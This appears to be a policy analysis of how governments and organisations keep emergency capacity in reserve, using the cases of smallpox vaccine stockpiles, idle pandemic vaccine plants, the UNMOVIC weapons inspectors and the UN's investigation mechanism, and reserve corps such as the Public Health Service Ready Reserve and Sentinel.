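The FDA approved ACAM2000 for mpox in August 2024 without a new trial in people, relying on experiments in which the vaccine protected monkeys from a lethal dose of the mpox virus. The decision was also supported by a study of people previously vaccinated with Dryvax, the older vaccine from which ACAM2000 descends, which estimated that Dryvax was 85% effective against mpox infection. The approval gives ACAM2000 a second possible use, but doctors will seldom have a reason to choose it if they can get Jynneos.

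ACAM2000 still has an advantage over Jynneos in a smallpox attack because it takes one dose rather than two given four weeks apart. Emergent BioSolutions argues that a single dose and vials that hold many doses suit mass vaccination. The company says ACAM2000 is still the main smallpox vaccine in the US stockpile.

In 2025 the US government nevertheless placed a $143.6 million order for Jynneos, more than twice the value of that year's order for ACAM2000. Pharmaceutical Technology's *US government exercises $144m option for smallpox/mpox vaccine contract* reports that the order was for a freeze-dried version, which is easier to stockpile, and that part of the payment depended on showing that it had a longer shelf life.

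Jynneos also has customers who use it. Britain routinely offers it to people at risk of mpox, and its health security agency signed a four-year supply contract in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bavarian Nordic Says UK Awarded It Four-Year Vaccine Supply Deal* (2026). In June Bavarian Nordic (2026) announced an order worth more than 700 million Danish kroner (over $100 million) from an unnamed government. By comparison, the foreign orders for ACAM2000 that Baker reported in March totaled $6.6 million.

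When people use a product every month, their purchases pay to keep its factory running and its staff in practice. This is the cheapest kind of warm base, when such a market exists. In 2008 the CDC could not have expected mpox to create one, but by the time it did, the government had put most of its money into the vaccine that suited that market less.

### A stockpile, a production line and a dependent supplier

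The smallpox contracts paid for a stockpile and a production line that still makes vaccine 18 years later. The line has delivered steadily but has never had to expand in an emergency, so no one knows whether it could triple its output in a crisis.

Less of the production line is also now in the US. Emergent restructured repeatedly between January 2023 and September 2025, cutting around 300 jobs, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. It also closed its plant in Rockville, one of the two places where the 2008 contract was meant to establish US production. The Canton plant still makes vaccines in bulk, but the only site Emergent now lists for filling vials and packaging is in Winnipeg, Canada. A Canadian plant poses little security risk, but even friendly governments may restrict exports in a pandemic.

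Emergent's finances are a further worry. In August 2026 the company lowered its revenue forecast for the year to between $645 million and $675 million, and its shares fell sharply, according to *Emergent BioSolutions Investigation Notice* (2026), an appeal to shareholders by the law firm Levi & Korsinsky. The US government is Emergent's largest customer, so if it orders too little, it may lose the production line, and it has no other supplier of ACAM2000.

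Because the government also buys Jynneos, it could still protect people if Emergent failed. Buying from two companies costs more than buying from one, but it gives the government a second factory in regular use, a different technology and some bargaining power. A funder with a small core in one university department might consider a similar backup, at least for the few skills it could not replace.

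### Three plants with almost nothing to make

The government took a different approach to pandemic vaccines. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, American manufacturers made a good vaccine, but most people could not get it until the virus had spread through the population. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created the Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. The centres were supposed to supply at least 50 million doses within four months of an influenza pandemic, and to help smaller companies develop emergency products in the meantime.

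The table shows what the government spent on each of the three, based on GAO's figures.

| Site | Building and equipping, 2012–2021 | Orders before Covid-19 | Reserving capacity for Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent, Baltimore | $137 million | $32 million | $506 million |
| Texas A&M University | $177 million | $1 million | $272 million |
| CSL Seqirus, North Carolina | $90 million | none | none (left in 2018) |
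| Total | $403 million | $33 million | $779 million |

The operators put in another $205 million for building and equipment. But before the pandemic, nearly all the orders were for small batches, such as material for clinical trials, and they averaged about $4 million a year for the whole programme. Officials at BARDA and one of the sites estimated that keeping a single plant ready costs $30–60 million a year. The 2008 smallpox contract, at $42.5 million a year, falls within that range.

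In 2018 a team from BARDA and the Defense Department found that two of the three centres were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%.

BARDA had expected private companies to fill the gap by hiring the plants, but few wanted to. They feared that the government would push them out in an emergency, and worried about delays at plants with no record of making FDA-approved products of this kind. The plants could not build that record without customers.

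BARDA also lacked money to pay the plants for staying ready. It sought funds for this, but HHS left them out of its budgets for 2018 to 2020. Representatives of one plant said they could not hire a full staff as a result. BARDA also avoided officially declaring the plants ready to serve developers, because it would then have owed them fees it could not afford.

### What happened in Baltimore

In April 2020, as the government was looking for places to make Covid-19 vaccines, BARDA's auditors found substantial evidence that the Baltimore plant did not follow good manufacturing practice. FDA inspectors found that employees had not been trained for their particular jobs and that the plant did too little to prevent contamination. In May the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract anyway. It also recommended the company to AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, which hired it to make their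 vaccines.

*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report for the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and the House oversight committee, describes what happened next. In June 2020 the FDA told Emergent that the plant was not ready for commercial production. The executive in charge of manufacturing privately said that "room to improve" was a "huge understatement" and that he had been warning his colleagues for years. Emergent started making AstraZeneca's vaccine in July. That summer it told HHS that most of its temporary employees had little or no experience making drugs.

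The plant lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbes that October and November. AstraZeneca sent its own experts, who blamed poor cleaning. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the building, employees removed labels that flagged a possible quality problem from two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. A consultant to Emergent concluded that they did it to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

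In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found a batch of its vaccine contaminated with AstraZeneca's. A Johnson & Johnson representative told congressional staff that workers had not been disposing of waste or decontaminating properly. Production stopped in April, and the plant never made AstraZeneca's vaccine again. Emergent resumed work on Johnson & Johnson's in August, but the problems continued. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, by August 2022 all the vaccine made since the restart, some 225 million doses, was unusable, and the total wasted at the plant had reached 525 million doses.

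The FDA eventually released about 180 million doses that the plant made before the shutdown, about a quarter of the vaccine it had started to make. Some of these doses were donated abroad.

Official accounts differ on the cost. HHS told the congressional investigators that Emergent received $330 million before the government ended the contract in November 2021. BARDA gave GAO a figure of $506 million for reserving capacity at the plant. Neither figure includes refitting the plant. In March 2025 Emergent sold it to Syngene, an Indian contract manufacturer, for about $36.5 million, roughly a quarter of what the government had spent on building and equipment. Emergent kept a right to secure capacity there, including for a future pandemic.

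### Disuse or bad management

GAO puts much of the blame on disuse. BARDA officials said a plant in regular production would already have had tested quality systems and experienced workers, whereas the centres had to develop both during the pandemic. These officials had an interest in blaming a shortage of money, since their office had overseen the programme and chosen the sites.

The congressional report, written for two Democratic committee chairs, is more critical of Emergent and of the Trump administration's decision to hire it. The removed labels are hard to explain by a lack of orders, and a company doesn't need years of practice to notice dirty floors and piles of rubbish. Making two new vaccines quickly in one building would also have strained a much better plant.

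Texas A&M's plant is useful evidence because a different organisation ran it. It received only $1 million of orders before the pandemic. BARDA's auditors found inconsistent records and departures from procedure at its main subcontractor, though nothing as bad as in Baltimore. GAO found that none of the centres could reliably make vaccine for the national population, which was the purpose of the reserve, although Texas A&M CIADM describes the decision to create its centre as an important success for the nation.

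Emergent delivered its 2019 order of smallpox vaccine by the end of that year, so it could run a production line that had regular work. The comparison with its Baltimore plant is not quite fair, because the smallpox vaccine, ACAM2000, was an established product and the Covid-19 vaccines were new. Still, disuse probably explains why the Baltimore plant was so unprepared, and bad management probably explains why it stayed that way after so many warnings.

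The idle capacity may also have made the government overconfident that it already had the plant it needed. Peter Marks, the FDA official responsible for vaccines, admitted that his agency had wrongly assumed Emergent's experience would carry over to the new work.

In 2023, GAO reviewed HHS's plan to replace the centres with a consortium that could include large manufacturers, whose ordinary business would keep their staff in practice. This would cost the government less than supporting idle plants. But companies worried that the government might take over their production lines in an emergency, and the plan had no dedicated funding. Officials at one of the old centres warned that without regular orders the new consortium would exist mostly on paper.

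A funder could make the same mistake with a pandemic core by paying for a laboratory or a database and leaving too little to run it. The government spent $403 million on building and equipping three centres. Officials estimated that keeping one existing plant in practice would cost $30–60 million a year, so the same money could have done that for roughly 7 to 13 years. If money is short, one small team that investigates real outbreaks every year is a better reserve than three centres that are used only in a pandemic.

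## The United Nations weapons inspectors for Iraq

The United Nations kept the weapons inspectors of its Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) waiting for three years, called them up at short notice, and closed the commission less than five years later. The Security Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999 to check that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) remained responsible for nuclear weapons.

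UNMOVIC replaced an earlier commission, UNSCOM, which had found and destroyed much of Iraq's arsenal since 1991. UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors from governments, and Iraq expelled them, using allegations that some were spies as an excuse. UNMOVIC therefore employed its inspectors as UN civil servants. It took over UNSCOM's equipment and archive, and some of its staff.

### Three years of preparation

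Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors until late 2002. In the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, Trevor Findlay, an arms verification specialist who directed a treaty compliance research centre in Ottawa, describes how they prepared while they waited. Under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA, they chose the most important sites to inspect, analysed the huge amount of information UNSCOM had collected and studied what had gone wrong for it. They also trained new inspectors, and because critics had called UNSCOM culturally insensitive, the courses covered Iraqi history, culture and politics. Some teams combined several kinds of expertise, so that a missile specialist would not overlook a clue about chemical weapons.

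Findlay's figures for the core's size date from after the 2003 invasion, when UNMOVIC was waiting again. It had 60 staff at its New York headquarters and a few local employees in Baghdad. Its roster listed 383 experts, of whom 33 were headquarters staff and 350 had jobs elsewhere. It also had standing arrangements with 11 laboratories around the world to analyse samples. All this cost about $12 million a year.

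The archive was at least as valuable as the staff. It recorded what earlier inspectors had seen at each site, so a new team could tell what had changed. UNMOVIC also worked with the laboratories, the governments that supported its training, and the IAEA, whose database it linked to its own. By June 2007 it had held 39 courses with the help of 14 governments. The experts on the roster cost almost nothing from day to day, and the host governments' support made them cheaper to train.

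According to Rosenberg's *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (2004), UNMOVIC expected that about 25 inspectors on its staff could leave within 24 hours and that the roster could follow within one to two weeks. At its peak, the commission had about 120 inspectors and 65 support staff. It spent about $80 million in the year of its inspections, including equipment it would keep and about $20 million for renting aircraft. The later core therefore had about a third of the peak staff and cost 15% of what the commission spent in that year.

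### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. The first inspectors reached Baghdad within three weeks and began work two days later. They had some warning, because Iraq had agreed in mid-September to let inspectors return. But a new organisation could hardly have recruited and trained a team and learned to use UNSCOM's records in the ten weeks between that agreement and the first inspection.

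In 111 days UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which nobody had inspected before. Teams usually had about eight members but ranged from two to 40. They first checked what had changed at known sites since 1998, and from mid-January they followed leads from documents, intelligence and earlier visits. Iraq did not keep them out of any site, although it delayed their reconnaissance flights and made it hard to interview scientists in private. The threat of invasion probably explains much of this cooperation, and good preparation would have been useless if Iraq had still refused to let the inspectors in.

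The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had continued or restarted its programmes to make weapons of mass destruction. They did find a few empty chemical warheads, apparently made before 1990, and missiles that exceeded the range limit. They had destroyed two-thirds of these missiles by the time they had to leave, shortly before the United States and its allies invaded.

The inspectors' conclusions held up well. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than six times as long as they had, with a team of 1,400 and much freer access. It found no stockpiles or revived programmes either. According to Rosenberg, the group spent $300 million in its first three months and was expected to need another $600 million. Findlay had reason to praise UNMOVIC because he wanted to preserve it, but this check came from governments that had expected to prove the inspectors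 wrong.

UNMOVIC had not shown before the war that Iraq was disarmed. The Acronym Institute took the title of UNMOVIC's *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003) from the commission's own verdict in February of that year. Blix still had at least 100 unanswered questions, many about anthrax and the nerve agent VX. The inspectors had visited only seven sites in the southern third of the country and had interviewed few of the scientists they wanted to see.

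The inspectors also learned that a core of specialists can lack an ordinary kind of expertise. Ewen Buchanan, who worked for both commissions, told The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, that the UN had sent leading weapons inspectors to a factory that Iraq said was making single-cell protein. Buchanan thought experts in single-cell protein would have seen within five minutes that the factory was not set up to make it. A pandemic core could have the same trouble if it employed only pandemic specialists and had no one to call about, say, poultry farming.

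### The proposals for a permanent body

After the invasion, UNMOVIC's staff in New York studied satellite images, wrote a history of Iraq's weapons programmes and trained people for inspections that might never happen. In *Preserving UNMOVIC*, Findlay (2004) warned that the organisation could gradually weaken as its best people left for more useful jobs. By then the permanent staff had fallen by about 10%, but the roster had not shrunk. The roster still had about 380 members in June 2007, more than four years after the last inspection in March 2003. A roster may be easier to sustain than a staff because its members can wait without giving up their careers. However, UNMOVIC's roster members had no inspections to carry out during those years, so nobody found out how well they had kept their skills.

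Findlay wanted the Security Council to keep UNMOVIC's name and structure and let it inspect any country the Council chose. He considered moving its work into the UN's disarmament department, but this would have put its budget under the control of the General Assembly's finance committees. Developing countries might have cut the budget because they feared inspections or had more urgent needs. The move could also have drawn the Secretary-General into disputes with powerful governments.

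Estimates of the staff required varied widely. Rosenberg suggested 30 to 35 inspectors and technical experts, plus fewer than 20 support staff. Ron Cleminson, one of the commissioners who advised UNMOVIC, proposed a core of 276. Findlay favoured a small staff with a trained roster, approved laboratories and well-maintained equipment.

The case for keeping UNMOVIC was strongest for biological weapons and missiles, because no other international body had inspectors for them. The IAEA could inspect nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997, had its own inspectors. The case was harder to make for missiles, because the 150-kilometre limit applied only to Iraq and no treaty gave the UN a general rule to enforce. But a treaty already banned biological weapons and allowed any member to ask the Security Council to investigate a suspected breach.

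Rosenberg argued that without a permanent body, the work would fall to a hastily assembled team whose members had uneven training and had never worked together. The Secretary-General could already send investigators if a government reported a chemical or biological attack, but had no authority to look for hidden weapons that nobody had used.

A permanent body faced reasonable objections. Iraq had cooperated under threat of invasion, and few governments wanted to threaten Iran, Syria or North Korea in the same way. France said that training inspectors from many countries might spread knowledge of how to make the weapons.

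Iraqi oil revenue had paid for UNMOVIC, and by 2006 Iraq was objecting that it needed the money, about $1 million a month, for reconstruction. Findlay suggested an endowment from wealthy governments and philanthropic foundations. At a 5% return, a $240 million endowment would have paid $12 million a year indefinitely.

The United States opposed keeping UNMOVIC, and any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a plan for its future. Security Council Report's *UNMOVIC* (2006), a briefing by a research organisation that follows the Council, describes a stalled debate. The European Union and the Secretary-General wanted to keep some of the expertise, perhaps as a roster. The EU had earlier discussed a permanent inspection capability within the UN, but some permanent members resisted and the Council had stopped discussing it. Many members did not want to reopen the quarrel over the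 war. Some may also have worried that the archive could show how their countries had helped supply Iraq's weapons programmes.

### The closure and the archive

On 29 June 2007 the Security Council voted 14 to none to end UNMOVIC's mandate immediately. Britain and the United States proposed the resolution, although in 2004 Findlay had counted Britain among the keenest to save the commission's capabilities. Russia abstained because UNMOVIC had never certified that Iraq was disarmed. As the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records, the Council encouraged governments to "maintain similar expertise for the future", but it did not assign or fund anyone to do so, and the remaining funds went to Iraq.

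UNMOVIC had finished its last training course, on petrochemical technology, a week earlier in Qatar. Its acting head, Demetrius Perricos, told the UN Security Council that he hoped the inspectors' expertise would not be "dispersed and lost to the United Nations" (record of the *5710th meeting*, 2007). "That roster of trained experts will wither," Buchanan told The Herald. He thought recreating what the UN had lost would take a lot of time and energy.

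The closure had some features of the smart shutdown that Birkler recommended for weapon production lines. Two days before the vote, UNMOVIC published an account of Iraq's weapons programmes that ran to about 1,400 pages and included lessons from the inspections. About a dozen employees stayed on for some months to sort the archive. They gave some equipment to other organisations, including surveillance cameras that went to the IAEA.

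The archive survived, but it is hard to use. Its boxes would stretch for 1.5 kilometres, and some of the papers explain how to make VX or turn anthrax into a weapon. According to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10*, the most sensitive documents were to stay closed for 60 years, with a committee of three to recommend any exceptions to the Council. This is sensible for instructions on making nerve agents, but it means that a new inspectorate could not simply train its staff from the archive. A funder leaving biosecurity would face a milder version of this problem, because it would have to decide in advance who could read the field's sensitive papers and who could give permission.

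The people were harder to keep. Buchanan moved to the UN's disarmament office, so some experience stayed in the organisation. But in October 2007, months after the commission's mandate had ended, the UN was still asking how to preserve the commission's expertise, according to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007).

### The investigation in Syria

The UN's main substitute for UNMOVIC in this area then became the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons, which dates from the 1980s. Governments nominate experts and laboratories, and the Secretary-General draws on them when a government reports an attack. Findlay had called the mechanism "largely moribund" when he proposed that a permanent inspectorate absorb it.

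In March 2013 the Syrian government reported a chemical attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, and blamed the rebels, who blamed the government. The Secretary-General appointed the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström to lead an investigation. The Secretary-General also asked the OPCW for a team of experts and the World Health Organization (WHO) for help with the medical side (United Nations, 2013). The heads of the OPCW and WHO groups signed the final report with Sellström.

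The team was ready long before it could start. According to the Stimson Center's *Investigating the use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, it waited in Cyprus, and diplomats argued for several months about which places it could visit. A larger or better-trained team would have had to wait too.

On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack struck Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The investigators reached the site five days later. Time lists five kinds of evidence in the investigators' report that the weapon was sarin, a nerve agent: remnants of missiles containing it, contamination around the site, interviews with survivors and health workers, the survivors' symptoms, and tests of their blood and urine. Laboratories that the OPCW had already approved in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland assisted the mission. Its final report concluded that attackers had also used chemical weapons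 on a smaller scale at Khan al-Asal and three other places, according to IELR Blog's *UN commission issues report confirming use of chemical weapons in Syria* (2017).

The UN was evidently able to carry out a competent chemical investigation six years after closing UNMOVIC. According to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission, the Secretary-General said afterwards that the work had shown the mechanism's "immense value", but that the technical teams could be better prepared and the partner organisations could cooperate more effectively. The UN's disarmament office then ran an exercise to learn from the investigation.

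### A larger roster with a smaller staff

The mechanism's roster is now much longer than UNMOVIC's was. In the table, the mechanism's figures are for July 2026 and come from *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the mechanism. The UNMOVIC figures are from after the 2003 invasion.

| | UNMOVIC | Secretary-General's mechanism |
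|---|---|---|
| What it could investigate | Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles | Alleged chemical or biological attacks in any country |
| Central staff | 60 | A team of five, including the head of the branch |
| Experts on the roster | 383 | 649, plus 139 consultants |
| Laboratories | 11 with standing arrangements | 102 nominated by governments |
| Funding | About $12 million a year from Iraqi oil | Voluntary gifts of money and services |

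The comparison makes the mechanism look stronger than it is, because a government can nominate someone without training them for an investigation, whereas UNMOVIC trained everyone it might send. UNODA started its present training programme in 2022 and has held seven basic courses. The latest, in Johannesburg in July 2026, lasted two weeks and had 16 participants. If the others were about the same size, roughly 110 people have taken one, or about a sixth of the current roster. Some others were trained before 2022, and in October 2025 UNODA held its first refresher course for people whose basic training was more than five years old.

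The courses teach things a scientist is unlikely to learn in an ordinary job. In Johannesburg the experts planned a mission, took samples, interviewed witnesses and wrote a report. Other courses cover crime scenes contaminated with germs, the rules for flying infectious samples across borders, and how investigators should respond if they are taken captive. Laboratories can test themselves on samples that Germany's public health institute sends out.

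UNODA also has some ways to test whether the roster would work. Each year it contacts the experts and laboratories to see who replies and who is available, and governments can ask for the results for the people they nominated. In 2022 it coordinated a full-scale field exercise in Berlin, which tested how quickly a team could deploy and carry out an investigation, according to IDSA (2025), an Indian research institute. It planned another simulation in Italy for the week ending 4 December 2026. People on UNMOVIC's roster received far more preparation, but UNMOVIC apparently had nothing like the annual availability check. Any funder with a reserve of experts could copy that check cheaply.

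Funding is less secure than it was for UNMOVIC. In January 2026 UNODA warned that donors' shortages had made its funding for the year "less predictable" and might reduce its activities. Britain gave $847,500 in March, about 7% of UNMOVIC's annual budget, or less after adjusting for inflation. Canada, Germany, Portugal, South Africa and Spain also contributed money, staff or facilities. Three courses with 42 places in total went ahead between May and July. A few cancelled contributions could apparently stop much of the training without changing the published size of the roster.

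The mechanism also needs political support. In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other countries asked the Secretary-General to review its rules, which date from 1989, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. Rules that old could well need revision, but a dispute over them could make the next investigation harder to start.

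That investigation might concern Sudan. In September, Euronews reported allegations that chemical weapons had been used there (*Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan*, 2026), and the UN said it was ready to investigate (Harisi, *UN ready to investigate use of chemical weapons in Sudan civil war*, 2026).

### What the closure cost

Closing UNMOVIC seems to have hampered the UN very little in Syria, because the OPCW supplied trained inspectors and its approved laboratories were available. The OPCW had regular work for its inspectors, checking that countries were destroying their chemical weapons, so it did not have to keep them idle in case of an attack. A government following Birkler's questions would look for this kind of substitute before paying to preserve anything.

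But the success in Syria in 2013 involved chemical weapons, and UNMOVIC's defenders thought its chemical expertise was the part least worth saving. Findlay wrote in 2004 that a permanent body would no longer need a large chemical staff, because the OPCW could do the work. The argument for keeping UNMOVIC was mostly about biological weapons and missiles, and Syria provides almost no evidence about those.

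A biological attack would be harder to investigate with borrowed staff. The WHO can send doctors and epidemiologists, but Rosenberg notes that it does not investigate unnatural causes of disease. Investigators may also have to work out whether an outbreak was natural or an attack. UNODA's training now concentrates on this problem, so the UN has rebuilt part of what it lost, but the current programme did not begin until 15 years after UNMOVIC's last course.

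The Secretary-General's mechanism also does a different job from UNMOVIC's. It investigates attacks, where there can be victims, weapons and contaminated soil to examine. Inspectors searching for a hidden programme may have none of these, and have to notice that a factory has the wrong equipment or that a company's purchases make no sense. UNMOVIC's site records and mixed teams were meant for that kind of search. If the Security Council wanted a similar search for biological weapons now, it would have to assemble a team largely from scratch.

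The Council has also saved about $234 million, before interest and inflation, by not keeping UNMOVIC from mid-2007 to the end of 2026 at $12 million a year. Rosenberg expected the Iraq Survey Group to cost much more, roughly $900 million, but the whole difference can't be counted as a saving from a permanent inspectorate, because the world already had such a team in 2003 and the invasion and the American search went ahead anyway. Even a core that does its work well can achieve little if the people who need its advice do not want it.

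On that evidence, closing the headquarters was defensible, but giving up the roster was probably a mistake. The 350 outside experts were already trained, had jobs elsewhere and had stayed on the list through four years without an inspection. A few staff at the disarmament office could have kept in touch with them and run refresher courses, starting with the biological specialists. The Council had such a plan to consider in 2006, when the EU and the Secretary-General suggested a roster. UNODA's team of five now does much the same work with a less thoroughly trained group.

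## Reserve corps for health emergencies and other crises

A funder can afford far more people in a reserve than in a standing core because reserve members earn their living elsewhere. But the funder then depends on employers to release them, on training they may have forgotten, and on their willingness to come. The UN kept hundreds of inspectors on such a roster for years, but nobody called them up again after 2003. Reserves for health emergencies, postwar recovery and unforeseen disasters have mostly stayed much smaller than their planners wanted.

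### The Public Health Service's Ready Reserve

The Commissioned Corps, the uniformed branch of the US Public Health Service, has about 5,500 doctors, nurses, engineers and other health professionals. They work in federal agencies until the government sends them to an emergency, and many of their posts are hard to leave empty. WGBH's *Public Health Service Poised To Create A Ready Reserve To Fight The Coronavirus* (April 2020) pointed out that sending an officer to New York or New Orleans could leave a federal prison or a Native American reservation with one fewer clinician.

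A reserve could send people to the emergency or fill in for the officers who went. One of the service's officials told Federal Times (*On the front lines of COVID response, this agency makes safety paramount*, 2020) that it had an older reserve before the Affordable Care Act. That law replaced it in 2010 with a new Ready Reserve Corps, which existed only in law for ten years. Boris Lushniak, who oversaw the Commissioned Corps from 2010 to 2015, blamed red tape. GAO's *HHS Emergency Responders* notes that Congress also had to amend the law in March 2020 so that reservists could receive certain pay and benefits. Admiral Giroir, a senior health official, had been asking for a change since 2018, and told New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) that it would have helped to have it years earlier.

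The service planned to commission 100 reservists in the 2021 budget year, half of them trained officers who were about to leave. HHS's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund*, a budget request for 2024, reports 66 reservists in 2022, against a target of 200, and 91 by February 2023. A funding shortage had capped the reserve at 100. The target for 2024 was 400. But that year MOAA's *Q&A*, a military officers' association's interview with the service's leaders, reported that the reserve had stalled at 95 inactive members. The service still listed the Ready Reserve as one of its three parts on its *Training* page in September 2026.

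Reservists sign a six-year contract and receive pay only while on duty. HHS requires them to train for an average of two weekends a month plus 14 days a year, or about 62 days a year in total, which is a lot for a nurse with a hospital job. Military reservists typically train one weekend a month and two weeks a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Duty Statuses*.

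HHS asked for $13.6 million a year to support 400 reservists and 31 full-time managers, or $34,000 per reservist. It also asked for $4.4 million for an emergency "strike team" of about 20 full-time officers, plus four administrators, or $220,000 per officer. Strike team officers can leave within eight hours, and in September 2021 they responded to one call within four. The money for one officer would pay for six or seven reservists, but it also buys a full-time health worker, since by 2024 these officers were working in military hospitals between emergencies.

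By February 2023, HHS had recorded 37 deployments of reservists on real missions, not counting joint training with the military. If nobody went twice, that is about 41% of those who had joined, but this doesn't measure how many could have gone at once. The deployments lasted 29 days on average, and 26 of the 37 were to the Indian Health Service to help with Covid-19 or RSV, another respiratory virus. This fits the purpose stated in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Ready Reserve factsheet*, which was to provide extra staff without taking clinicians away from places that struggle to find them.

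Although the reserve was useful, Congress gave it no regular budget from 2020 to 2023, and it ran on start-up money from the 2020 stimulus law. As with the idle vaccine plants, the government had paid to set up the reserve but not to run it. HHS also still lacked the authority to give reservists the leave rights and health insurance it wanted for them, or to let them draw reserve pay alongside another federal salary.

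### The Civilian Response Corps

The State Department tried a similar idea for countries in or recovering from conflict. The Bush administration created an office for this work in 2004. In 2008 Congress authorised a Civilian Response Corps with three tiers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping and Stabilization Missions Abroad*. Active members were government employees who prepared for missions full time, standby members were government employees with other jobs, and the reserve was to recruit from outside the federal government. The plan was for about 250 active members, 2,000 on standby and 2,000 in the reserve.

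Congress funded the first two tiers but not the reserve, and in 2012 the U.S. Department of State still offered only two ways to serve. The corps sent people to places such as Afghanistan and Sudan, but without the reserve it had no ready supply of city engineers, judges or police trainers, who seldom work for the federal government.

If their supervisors agreed, standby members had to be available within 30 days, for up to 90 days at a time. They might get two weeks of training a year, while active members had to do at least eight. The U.S. Department of State's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that standby members without a security clearance had to apply for one when called up. A clearance can take months, so some of them probably wouldn't have been ready within 30 days. A funder with a reserve could avoid much of this delay by arranging clearances, visas and employers' written consent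 in advance, which costs little compared with salaries.

In 2011 the department folded the office into a new bureau, and the corps later lapsed. It had lost its outside reserve, which should have been its cheapest tier, and had to justify its active members' full salaries between missions. A House bill in the current U.S. Congress would create a Diplomatic Reserve Corps of trained people whom the department could call up when needed. If it passes, the department will have to recruit a reserve largely from scratch.

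### ALERT and Sentinel

People worried about existential risk have tried to build a reserve of their own, for emergencies they can't identify in advance. In 2022 Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech proposed an Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team, or ALERT, in *Case for emergency response teams*. The idea came from Epidemic Forecasting, a research group that formed quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic and advised legislators and international bodies. The group was mainly short of project managers. Kulveit and Leech thought it had worked only because its core members already knew each other, and that it would have done much better if they had trained together beforehand.

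The ALERT proposal was for a reserve of 30 to 50 people, each at least 90% likely to be able to switch to an emergency at two days' notice. A full-time team seemed unlikely to work because the best people would give up too much while waiting. Academics, consultants and the self-employed seemed the most likely recruits. The reservists would meet every year for an exercise of 7 to 14 days. A small permanent staff would keep the organisation legally ready to hire people and spend money, and someone would monitor events for a clearly specified trigger.

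By late 2022 ALERT had seed funding, a board and about 50 candidates, but no director. One volunteer wrote that they thought they had signed up but had heard nothing, so they had just signed up again. ALERT never grew beyond five people and a list of contacts. One organiser later explained that they had been trying to find a leader and funding at the same time, when each depended on the other.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, then restarted the project on a much smaller budget, and it became Sentinel. In *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, his funding request on the charity crowdfunding site Manifund, he planned to have the keenest reservists ask their bosses whether they could drop their day jobs in an emergency. He never received the old list of candidates. Instead, according to his *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, the previous organisers wrote to the people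 on it and pointed them to a new form, and most were lost in the transition. A funder who inherits another group's roster should probably expect similar losses.

Sentinel's forecasters publish a weekly brief on global risks, and its reserve is supposed to act if they see a catastrophe coming. Sentinel's *Emergency response team* asks reservists to take part in occasional exercises and to warn people on their other projects that an emergency will take priority. Sentinel wants capable, independent people, ideally without a traditional job, whom it calls "capable strays". This sensibly avoids depending on employers, but it rules out most people with senior posts in hospitals, laboratories or ministries.

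The reserve is cheap. In their 2024 *Sentinel funding memo*, Sempere and his co-founder Rai Sur budgeted $50,000 a year for a team of 20. Including overheads, this comes to $3,250 per reservist, about a tenth of the cost of a Ready Reserve officer. If the founders spent half their time on the reserve, their salaries would raise the cost per reservist to about $7,500.

Sentinel has partly convened the team once, during and after Iranian strikes on Israel. The forecasters had warning a week ahead and again the day before. The reservists learned how to assemble faster, but took no action. Sempere wrote on Manifund that he felt much better about the group's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than about its ability to respond.

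In 2025 Sentinel's founders reported that they had put less effort into emergency response because they lacked the money (Sur and Sempere, in *Sentinel*). They also thought a fixed reserve team had been needlessly limiting. They proposed replacing it with an alert system that would record volunteers' skills when they signed up, and would cost $130,000 to develop and run for the first year. By July 2026 Sentinel listed nine members of the response team and described the team as "somewhat inactive".

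Unlike nurses in the Ready Reserve, Sentinel's reservists don't know even roughly what an emergency will require of them, which makes it hard to train them or decide when to call them. The founders' favourite precedent is VaccinateCA, whose volunteers phoned pharmacies to find out where Americans could get a Covid-19 vaccine and did it better than the authorities. But VaccinateCA came together within days, after the need was obvious and without any reserve. Its success is evidence that talented outsiders can help in a crisis, but only weak evidence that someone has to keep a list of them beforehand. A list might still save a few days, which could matter a lot in a fast-moving catastrophe.

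### When reservists already have jobs in the emergency

A hospital needs its intensive-care nurses during a pandemic, so a government that also counts them as a reserve is counting them twice. HHS made the same objection about another of its reserves, the National Disaster Medical System, which enrols health workers and others as part-time disaster responders. In 2020 it told GAO that a pandemic was outside the system's primary scope because the responders should be helping through their civilian jobs. HHS had therefore left them out of its planning for Covid-19, but it still deployed more than 1,200 of them.

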